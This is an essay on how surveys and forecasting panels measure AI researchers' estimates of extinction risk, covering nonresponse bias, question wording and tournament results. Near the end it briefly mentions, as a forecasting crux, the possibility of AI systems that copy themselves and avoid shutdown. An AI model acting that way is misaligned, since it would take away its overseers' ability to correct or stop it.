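Even with a perfect list, most people don't reply. The resulting bias has a simple formula:

bias = nonresponse rate × (average among those who answer − average among those who do not)

The average for everyone on the list is a weighted average of the people who replied and those who didn't. The error from using only the replies is therefore the share who didn't reply multiplied by the difference between the two groups' average answers. It is zero if everybody replies or if the two groups' averages are the same. The organisers know what share didn't reply, but they almost never know how much the groups differ.

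The formula alone allows for very large errors. Suppose 15% of the people on a list reply, and 40% of those who reply are worried, meaning they give extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance. The true share of worried people on the list is 6% if none of the non-respondents are worried and 91% if all of them are. Neither extreme is plausible, so the likely error depends on how much respondents and non-respondents could plausibly differ.

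The commenter lilly argued under Grace's post that the gap could be large, because researchers who don't care about AI risk may not have opened the survey. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others, the true share of worried researchers would be about 20% instead of 40%. The exact figure is 18%. Suppose 180 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and 33% of them reply, compared with 11% of the rest. About 60 of the 150 replies would then come from worried researchers, which is 40%.

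| | Replied | Did not reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 60 | 122 | 182 |
| Not worried | 90 | 728 | 818 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Share worried | 40% | 14% | 18% |

The formula also gives a bias of about 22 percentage points, which is the nonresponse rate of 0.85 times the gap of about 26 points between 40% and 14%.

If worried people are *k* times as likely as others to reply to a survey, and they make up a share *s* of respondents, their share of everyone invited is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

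| How likely worried researchers are to reply, compared with others | True share if the survey finds 40% |
|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 18% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| One and a half times as likely | 31% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| Two-thirds as likely | 50% |

Christiano thought a ratio of three was implausibly large and that even two would surprise him. The invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI, so opinions about risk had no obvious way to affect who opened it. He also mentioned the "piranha problem", a statistician's argument that many large effects can't all act on the same outcome without swamping one another. If a view so loosely connected to the invitation could double someone's chance of replying, dozens of other views should be able to as well. The largest ratios Grace's team had measured between groups, such as academics and industry researchers,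 were about 1.5, and he guessed that the effect of opinions was no bigger. If he is right, the true share is between 30% and 50%.

This guess is sensible, but it relies on a comparison that may not hold. People in industry probably reply less because they are busy or don't need the money. Someone who finds the whole subject ridiculous has a more direct reason to refuse, if they realise what the subject is. Even at the ratio Christiano rejected, nearly one researcher in five would give at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. For that share to fall to 5%, worried researchers would have to be more than twelve times as likely to reply as the others.

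Lilly was not persuaded, and pointed out that leading medical journals generally want response rates above 60%. AI Impacts answers that 15% is normal for a survey like this. It cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. But a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

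The difference between ESPAI's 15% response rate and the UCL survey's 4% also matters less than it seems. The nonresponse rates are 85% and 96%, so the same difference in opinion between people who replied and people who didn't would bias the UCL result only about an eighth more. A lower response rate makes a large difference in opinion more possible, and the UCL team has less evidence that the difference in its survey is small. But the survey's main result on extinction would hold even with quite a lot of bias. In Karanam's table, 3.4% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. If such people had been only a third as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would still be under 10%.

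### An early attempt to reach the people who hadn't replied

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups to take a survey, and 170 answered, a response rate of 31% (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to give the probability that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

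| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |

Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups were drawn, and they attributed those groups' high response rates to people knowing who was asking. These two groups also gave catastrophe the highest probability. The mean probability across all respondents was 18%, but it falls to about 12% if each group is weighted by the number of people on its list instead of the number who replied. Uneven response therefore raised the overall figure by half, in a survey whose response rate was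 twice ESPAI's.

Müller and Bostrom were more concerned that sceptics were refusing to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the first conference and a famous critic of AI, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three of the 28 then responded.

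Müller and Bostrom compared the three late respondents with the earlier ones on when such machines would exist, but not on the risk of catastrophe. The two highly cited authors expected the machines sooner than the average for their group. The philosophy conference's one late respondent gave a date earlier than that group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected later dates, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence. People who answer only after several emails are also probably the non-respondents most like those who answered at once. The other 25, perhaps including people like Dreyfus, never answered.

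### ESPAI's checks

Grace's team instead tried to keep opinion from affecting who replied. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It did name some of the organisers and link to earlier surveys, so a curious or well-informed recipient could have worked out more. In 2022 Grace had tried different combinations of logos on the invitation, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about extinction. All the combinations got initial response rates of 8% to 9%. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, but if the institute's logo had strongly attracted worried researchers, the rates would probably have differed.

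The team also paid respondents $50, or gave the same amount to charity. In a pilot, the team made this offer to 5% of the list and not to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone and followed it with at least four reminders. Payment should reduce bias from opinions, because people who answer for $50 don't need to care about the subject. It may also attract students more than well-paid company researchers. When lilly suggested paying a smaller sample $100 each, Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate".

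In the 2023 survey, 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so few respondents could have quit over the questions about extinction. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Even if all of them left because the subject seemed silly, counting them as unworried would only lower a result of 40% to 34%.

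This check is much weaker for 2022, the year of the widely quoted 48%. Of that year's 738 respondents, only 73% finished the survey, and 559 answered the question behind that figure. If all the others were unworried, the share would fall to 36%. There is no particular reason to think they were, but people who quote the 48% can't rely on the completion rate from 2023.

To see who was underrepresented, the team looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

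These differences probably had little effect on the result. Respondents from industry and from universities both gave a median 5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. Women expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they made up only about a tenth of each group. If people in Asia resemble those who studied there, their low response rate made the measured level of concern slightly too low. Seniority may have had the opposite effect, depending on how one measures it. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59% of those with over 1,000 citations and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field.

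AI Impacts puts the most weight on a check of respondents with little interest in the subject. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers can't have been a large part of the sample. Those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Those who had thought little or very little gave 5%, the same as the whole group, so the headline median doesn't depend on enthusiasts.

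### What the checks leave open

Public records can show where a researcher works but not what they think about extinction, so comparing those records cannot reveal whether people who answer the survey differ in their views or interest from people who don't. Of two professors with the same age, sex and citation count, one might respond because they find the subject worthwhile while the other deletes the email. The check on people who had thought little about the subject has a similar limitation because it compares respondents only with each other, and the uninterested people who took the survey may differ from those who didn't.

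Some researchers do refuse because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich declined over the assumptions built into the questions. For the 2024 survey, Grace's team added a link where non-respondents could quickly explain why they weren't taking part. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent possible consequences of such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or a shift in attention from present problems to long-term risks. A small informal poll suggested to Grace that about 10% of non-respondents might have refused because of their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high. If it were 10%, all of them were unworried, and the other non-respondents resembled those who replied, a result of 40% would fall to about 37%.

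So the known refusals make little difference, and the larger uncertainty comes from the many people who ignored the email for reasons nobody recorded. Their answers would probably have left the median at 5%, because so many respondents chose that figure. The share who gave at least 10% could change more, and it would be unwise to base an argument on whether it is 38% or 48%.

Christiano considered nonresponse a smaller problem than how little most respondents had thought about the question. He believed typical researchers, like most of the public, haven't considered the effects of AI very seriously but intuitively find a range of bad outcomes plausible. He also noted that nonresponse interferes less with comparisons over time. If worried people are over-represented to the same degree in each survey, every survey will overstate concern, but the change from one to the next will be about right.

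The 2024 survey would allow the next comparison, but in June 2026 AI Impacts still described its results as "coming soon". The most useful addition to a future survey would be a better version of what Müller and Bostrom tried. A team could pick a few hundred non-respondents at random, offer them far more than $50, and telephone them if necessary. AI Impacts itself suggests paying some people much more to estimate nonresponse bias. If half of that group answered and gave roughly the same probabilities as the original respondents, the argument about nonresponse would be nearly settled.

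## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Two large surveys of AI researchers asked such different questions that the same people could have given both sets of answers, even though the results appear to disagree about extinction. The 2023 ESPAI asked respondents to estimate the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The UCL team asked "What worries you most about AI?", and Karanam reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. The teams also invited different people, which may explain some of the gap.

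A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, so both results can be true. But if both surveys had reached the same researchers, more than nine in ten of those who gave extinction at least a 10% chance would have had to name some other worry.

ESPAI's results suggest that experts asked to name a single worry may have to leave out another they also hold. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents, about half of the total, how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. Of those asked directly about extinction, at least 41% gave it a 10% chance or more. If the two groups were alike, at least a quarter of respondents held both views.

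### Codes that border on existential risk

Karanam sorted the UCL answers by hand under 50 codes. Existential risk was only the sixteenth most common code, but four others cover related topics.

| Code | What the answers were about | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values, or under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm | 3.4% |
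| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | AI being unsafe, without details | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | People losing agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |
| Sum | | 12.0% |

The sum is three and a half times the 3.4%, and slightly more than the share for malicious use, the most common code at 10.6%. But it probably counts some people twice. The shares for all 50 codes add up to about 137%, which means many answers must have more than one code. Someone who wrote that AI would escape our control and kill everyone could appear in two of these rows. If the codes overlapped as much as possible, the five would cover only 4% of the answers.

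Another of Karanam's figures gives a rough idea of the overlap. Four codes about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers mention at least one. If the five codes in the table overlap to the same degree, they cover about 11% of answers. The overlap may well be greater, since someone writing about extinction is quite likely to mention control.

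Some of these answers also have little to do with extinction. Karanam's example for "advanced AI" reads, in full, "I think the most interesting one is AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. But a researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus was probably counted under malicious use. The share who named extinction or a closely related danger is hard to determine without rereading the answers, but it is probably between 3.4% and 11%. Even 11% is far below ESPAI's 38%, so the choice of codes explains only a small part of the difference between the surveys.

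### Four questions about much the same outcome

To measure the risk, ESPAI first had every respondent assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Later, each respondent got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each question began "What probability do you put on" and named a possible cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The shares in the last column come from Grace and colleagues' 2025 journal version of the paper.

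| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming the machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Cause: "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Cause: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Cause: "future AI advances", adding "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

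The answers about control don't make sense as probabilities, although Grace and colleagues call the answers to the direct questions mostly consistent and the medians are fairly close. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median was twice as high. Chance would rarely produce a three-point gap in the means between groups of this size, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 10% and 5%. Naming a mechanism probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

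The mean for "extremely bad" is also odd, because it was the lowest of the four even though two features of the question should have raised it. The category is at least as broad as the outcome in the direct questions, and respondents had to assume the existence of the machines that most catastrophe scenarios involve. Some respondents might expect weaker AI to do the damage before such machines exist. More likely, the mean was low because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less for each.

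Adding a 100-year deadline to the question left the median answer at 5% and lowered the share of respondents who answered at least 10% from 47% to 41%. Either respondents think most of the danger is in the next century, or they paid little attention to the deadline. The results can't show which, because nobody answered both versions.

Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that researchers as a group must put the total risk at 5% or more, because if the median is 5% for the next hundred years, it should be at least 5% for all time. By the same reasoning, the median for the broadest question should be at least as high as the control question's 10%, but it was 5% among the people who were asked it. A safer conclusion is that a typical AI researcher answers with a small round number. Answers also varied much more between respondents than between wordings. The middle half of the answers to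 the first direct question spanned 19 percentage points.

### Extinction and disempowerment in one answer

AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment together to include futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. That is a reasonable choice if the goal is only to learn how many researchers fear a permanent catastrophe.

When one question covers both extinction and disempowerment, two people with very different expectations can give the same answer. One may put nearly all of a 10% estimate on an engineered virus that kills everyone, and the other on a world where people survive but machines make all the important decisions. A government choosing between tighter security at biology labs and limits on what officials may delegate to AI would want to know which view is more common. Grace accepts that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead,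 especially if the two outcomes bring different causes to mind. Her evidence that many respondents weren't thinking of literal extinction comes from their written comments, some of which named other risks, and from conversations with AI researchers.

"Disempowerment" is also much vaguer than "extinction". Respondents had to decide for themselves whether it covers a future where humans live comfortably but have handed their big decisions to machines, or one where a permanent worldwide dictatorship relies on AI, leaving a few humans in charge and almost everyone else powerless. People who count these cases should give higher estimates than people who don't, even if they expect the same future.

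Combining the outcomes also makes surveys harder to compare. The AI experts in the XPT gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with ESPAI's 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. This doesn't necessarily mean the XPT experts were less worried, because their question had a narrower outcome and an earlier deadline, and they spent months on the exercise. Asking about each outcome separately would remove much of this difficulty, though it would require one more question.

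### Every task or every job

The wording made a much bigger difference in ESPAI's questions about timing. One question was about when machines will be able to outperform human workers at every task, and the other was about when they will be able to do so in every occupation. For both, respondents were told to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt. The combined forecasts give a 50% chance by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation. They give a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

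Experts expected the automation of all occupations to come later than the automation of all tasks, by 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. The dates should be close, because a job consists of tasks. If anything, the occupations should come first, since machines that can do every task can do every job.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap in answers, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the task question. And before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job they expected to be among the last automated, most often one in computing or mathematics. Thinking about the hardest case just before the main question could easily lead them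 to give a later date. In the earlier preprint, Grace and colleagues also suspect, from testing the questions, that some people imagine physical work when they think about jobs but not when they think about tasks, or consider adoption despite being told not to.

The answer format matters here too. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and supplied the number of years, as the climate experts in the 1977 poll supplied temperatures. The other half were given fixed years and supplied the probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers before any processing.

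| What respondents supplied | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Some respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, while others were given years and asked for probabilities. For tasks, even odds were 20 years away in one format and 40 in the other. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio, 17 years to 34, after fitting curves to the individual answers. For occupations, people who supplied years typically reached even odds after 70 years, while people who supplied probabilities typically gave only a 10% chance within 50. One reason may be that people given fixed probabilities have to name a date for 90%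 even if they doubt it will ever happen, while people given a fixed year can answer 0%.

Grace and colleagues give the two formats equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. Stewart and Glantz give evidence that fixed values reduce overconfidence, but it concerns how wide people's ranges are, not whether their dates are too early or too late. Comparisons over time are safer. In 2023, even the format that produces later dates gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022, so the shift towards earlier dates is unlikely to be an effect of the format.

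Adamczewski thinks that publishing separate results for tasks and occupations lets readers choose the one they like. Of 20 works that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave at least one of the two results; six gave only the result for tasks and one gave both. Adamczewski therefore pools the two questions and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling discourages selective quotation, but the 2073 date depends on weighting the two questions equally, and it combines answers that contradict each other. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on this "undefined or unstable". That objection seems reasonable, because someone whose date moves by decades when "task" becomes "occupation" probably had no settled date in mind.

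### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

Wording has had a far larger effect on answers from members of the public. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, and his colleagues surveyed 912 college graduates as a comparison group for the XPT and published the results in 2023. Karger describes the experiment in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024).

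The graduates first gave percentages. Karger's team then surveyed the same sample again, asking them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. This time they also saw ten examples of events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate for extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples |
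|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000, while the ratio between the two estimates rose only from 40% to 50%. These people may have had a view on how AI compares with other dangers but no view on how large the dangers are.

Karger's explanation is that people who give a small number often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. That may be right, but his team changed both the examples and the answer format, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The examples of rare events could have worked as anchors, as the end of the temperature curve may have for the climate experts in the 1977 poll. Respondents may also have taken the second request as a hint that their first answers were too high. Testing each format with and without the examples, on four new groups, would separate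 these possibilities.

The smaller numbers are not necessarily better either. A probability of 1 in 30 million would make extinction from AI by 2100 a hundred times less likely than a given person's death by lightning. That is a very confident forecast about a quickly changing technology, and it is hard to see what could have justified it. Karger does not conclude which figures are right, and says that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

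In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues against reading ESPAI's 5% as a similar artefact that stands for a much smaller probability. She argues that someone whose true estimate is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. If 5% did mean less than 1%, it would be unclear what the many answers of 10% and 50% meant. She also knows of only one observation of the effect, and doubts that the prompted answers are more reliable than ordinary ones. Finally, if the effect were real and lasting, people who think a lot about AI should come across other rare events and lower their estimates, but the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about the subject gave estimates at least as high as the rest.

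Her argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because Karger's graduates also had a median of 5% for extinction from any cause, and they abandoned that figure. The argument from experience is also incomplete, since worried people are more likely to think about AI in the first place. She is right that one experiment on the public is weak evidence about AI researchers, whose training in mathematics should help them with small probabilities. But the effect could be much weaker in researchers and still matter. If it were a thousand times weaker, it would still turn 5% into less than 0.01%. Repeating Karger's experiment on a few hundred ESPAI respondents would be cheap and very informative.

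Answer options can also raise estimates. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked people who had come to Harvard to hear Soares argue that advanced AI threatens human extinction a version of ESPAI's broadest extinction question (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). They replaced the blank answer box with seven ranges and told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Before the talk, the median answer from 89 people was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% in ESPAI.

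Most of that gap presumably comes from who attends such a talk. But six of the seven ranges start at 5% or higher, so an undecided person who picks the middle one has chosen a chance of about 50%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to tick the same box as someone who thinks it is 4%. The added assumption probably raised the answers too, because it excludes regulation as a way to avoid the risk. Kestin and Soares mention the audience, the ranges, the assumption and the passage of time as possible reasons for the difference.

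### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the 2023 ESPAI, told Scientific American that many of its questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He argued that asking for the probability of extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival. He said that if respondents must also assume that machines will outperform people at everything, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion.

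The assumption about machines can't easily explain the 5%, because the three direct questions don't include it and their answers were no lower than those to the question about long-run outcomes, which does. But respondents had seen the assumption earlier in the survey, so it may still have influenced their answers to the direct questions.

His broader point, that the questions suggest a threat, is harder to dismiss. Respondents could enter 0%, but asking about extinction implies that it is worth asking about. Grace points out in the FAQ that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. This shows that the survey covered more than extinction, but the wording could still have influenced the answers. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check whether that half gave lower estimates.

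The UCL question, "What worries you most about AI?", presupposes that the respondent is worried, and only 1.4% of answers expressed no concern. ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes allowed for both good and bad ones, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely. A reader who saw only the UCL answers might think the field is more pessimistic than it is.

Grace's main reply to Dietterich is that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask, though not to the exclusion of everything else. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about it, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Under every wording, at least 38% of respondents gave a 10% chance or more, which would be unlikely if the field dismissed the idea. Grace's reply is a strong defence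 of asking the question, but a much weaker defence of using the 5% figure in a calculation.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism, the AI's capabilities or a timeframe. More detail would make the answers easier to interpret but might not make them less alarming, since ESPAI's question about failing to control AI named a mechanism and got the highest estimates of the four.

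Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and noted that the survey didn't ask them to justify their predictions. He is probably right, since the survey took about 15 minutes.

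## Drawing probabilities from panels and combining them

Structured elicitation is meant to get past the first impressions that a 15-minute survey collects. The organisers recruit a smaller panel, pay its members for hours or weeks of work, and usually let them read one another's reasons before revising their numbers. MIT Sloan reports that Saeri and colleagues, who used a multi-round format called the Delphi method, also kept contributions anonymous. This presumably made it easier to disagree with a famous colleague.

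A good forecasting question has a resolution rule that lets a stranger decide years later whether the event happened. LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, didn't count this because Anthropic had already released the models. With a strict rule, everyone judges the same event, but it may not be quite the one readers care about.

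Even carefully written questions can fail. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in schools because panelists had interpreted it in opposite ways (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

Once a question resolves, the organisers can score the forecasts. For yes-or-no questions they often use the Brier score, which dates from 1950:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

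The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who said 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Someone who said 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Because the score squares the error, forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% and reports 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. Reporting either 10% or 30% would raise it to 0.17. However, Murphy and colleagues note that a large prize for the top scorer can reward exaggeration, because a forecaster who has to come first may have a better chance of winning by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe.

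The Brier score is much less useful for forecasts of extinction. If extinction happens, no one will be left to score them, and if it doesn't, forecasts for 2100 can't be scored until then. The score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.00000001. The first forecast is a hundred times the second, but the difference in score is too small to motivate forecasters.

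### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them experts and the rest superforecasters. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 specialised in AI. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally while reviewing another team's work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants could earn money for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. Since the long-range questions couldn't be scored in time, the organisers also tested rewarding people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

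The table gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
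| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

In relative terms, the two groups disagreed least about the most distant date. They also disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe, so a good part of the dispute was over whether a disaster that killed hundreds of millions would go on to kill nearly everyone.

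Months of argument did little to close the gap. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so the AI estimates may reflect a general sense of how dangerous the world is as well as beliefs about AI.

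Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations for the lack of agreement. The teams argued in written threads, mostly under anonymous usernames, and one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details by then. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. So the XPT is decent evidence that this kind of exchange doesn't produce agreement, but weaker evidence that other kinds would also fail.

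The experts were also an unusual sample. One commenter gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Another, quoting the full report, says about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement often worry about existential risk, so some of the gap between the groups may be a gap between people inside and outside the movement.

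Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This might mean that good judges of argument find the risks small, or only that superforecasters, who gave lower estimates anyway, have more practice at predicting others' forecasts.

### Scores on 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

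They were both badly wrong about AI, in the same direction. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
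| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. A forecast of 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. The four questions aren't really separate tests, since the same advances in language models affected all of them, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred, which matters to anyone using the XPT's AI forecasts.

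The experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, but they differed on particular subjects. The experts were less wrong about AI. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is the best evidence in the report for combining forecasts, but it still didn't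 beat the formula that extended current trends. Participants' accuracy on these questions was unrelated to their estimates of long-range risk.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive exercise called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, who thought existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 very unlikely, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had suggested the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

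The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The two groups converged only slightly, and partly because of outside events. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments. The participants therefore looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. In the institute's example, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. The sceptic will move to 3.37% if it happens and to 0.41% if it doesn't. The weighted average must still be 1%, because a person who expected to end up higher ought to raise the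 estimate now. A good crux is one where the two revised estimates are far apart.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. A negative one would reassure the other side, because years would have passed without such abilities appearing. But the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

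The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Economic effects and most measures of AI capability, though often debated, were poor cruxes for both groups.

The two groups agreed much more about the long term. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from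 the many species that died out after humans arrived.

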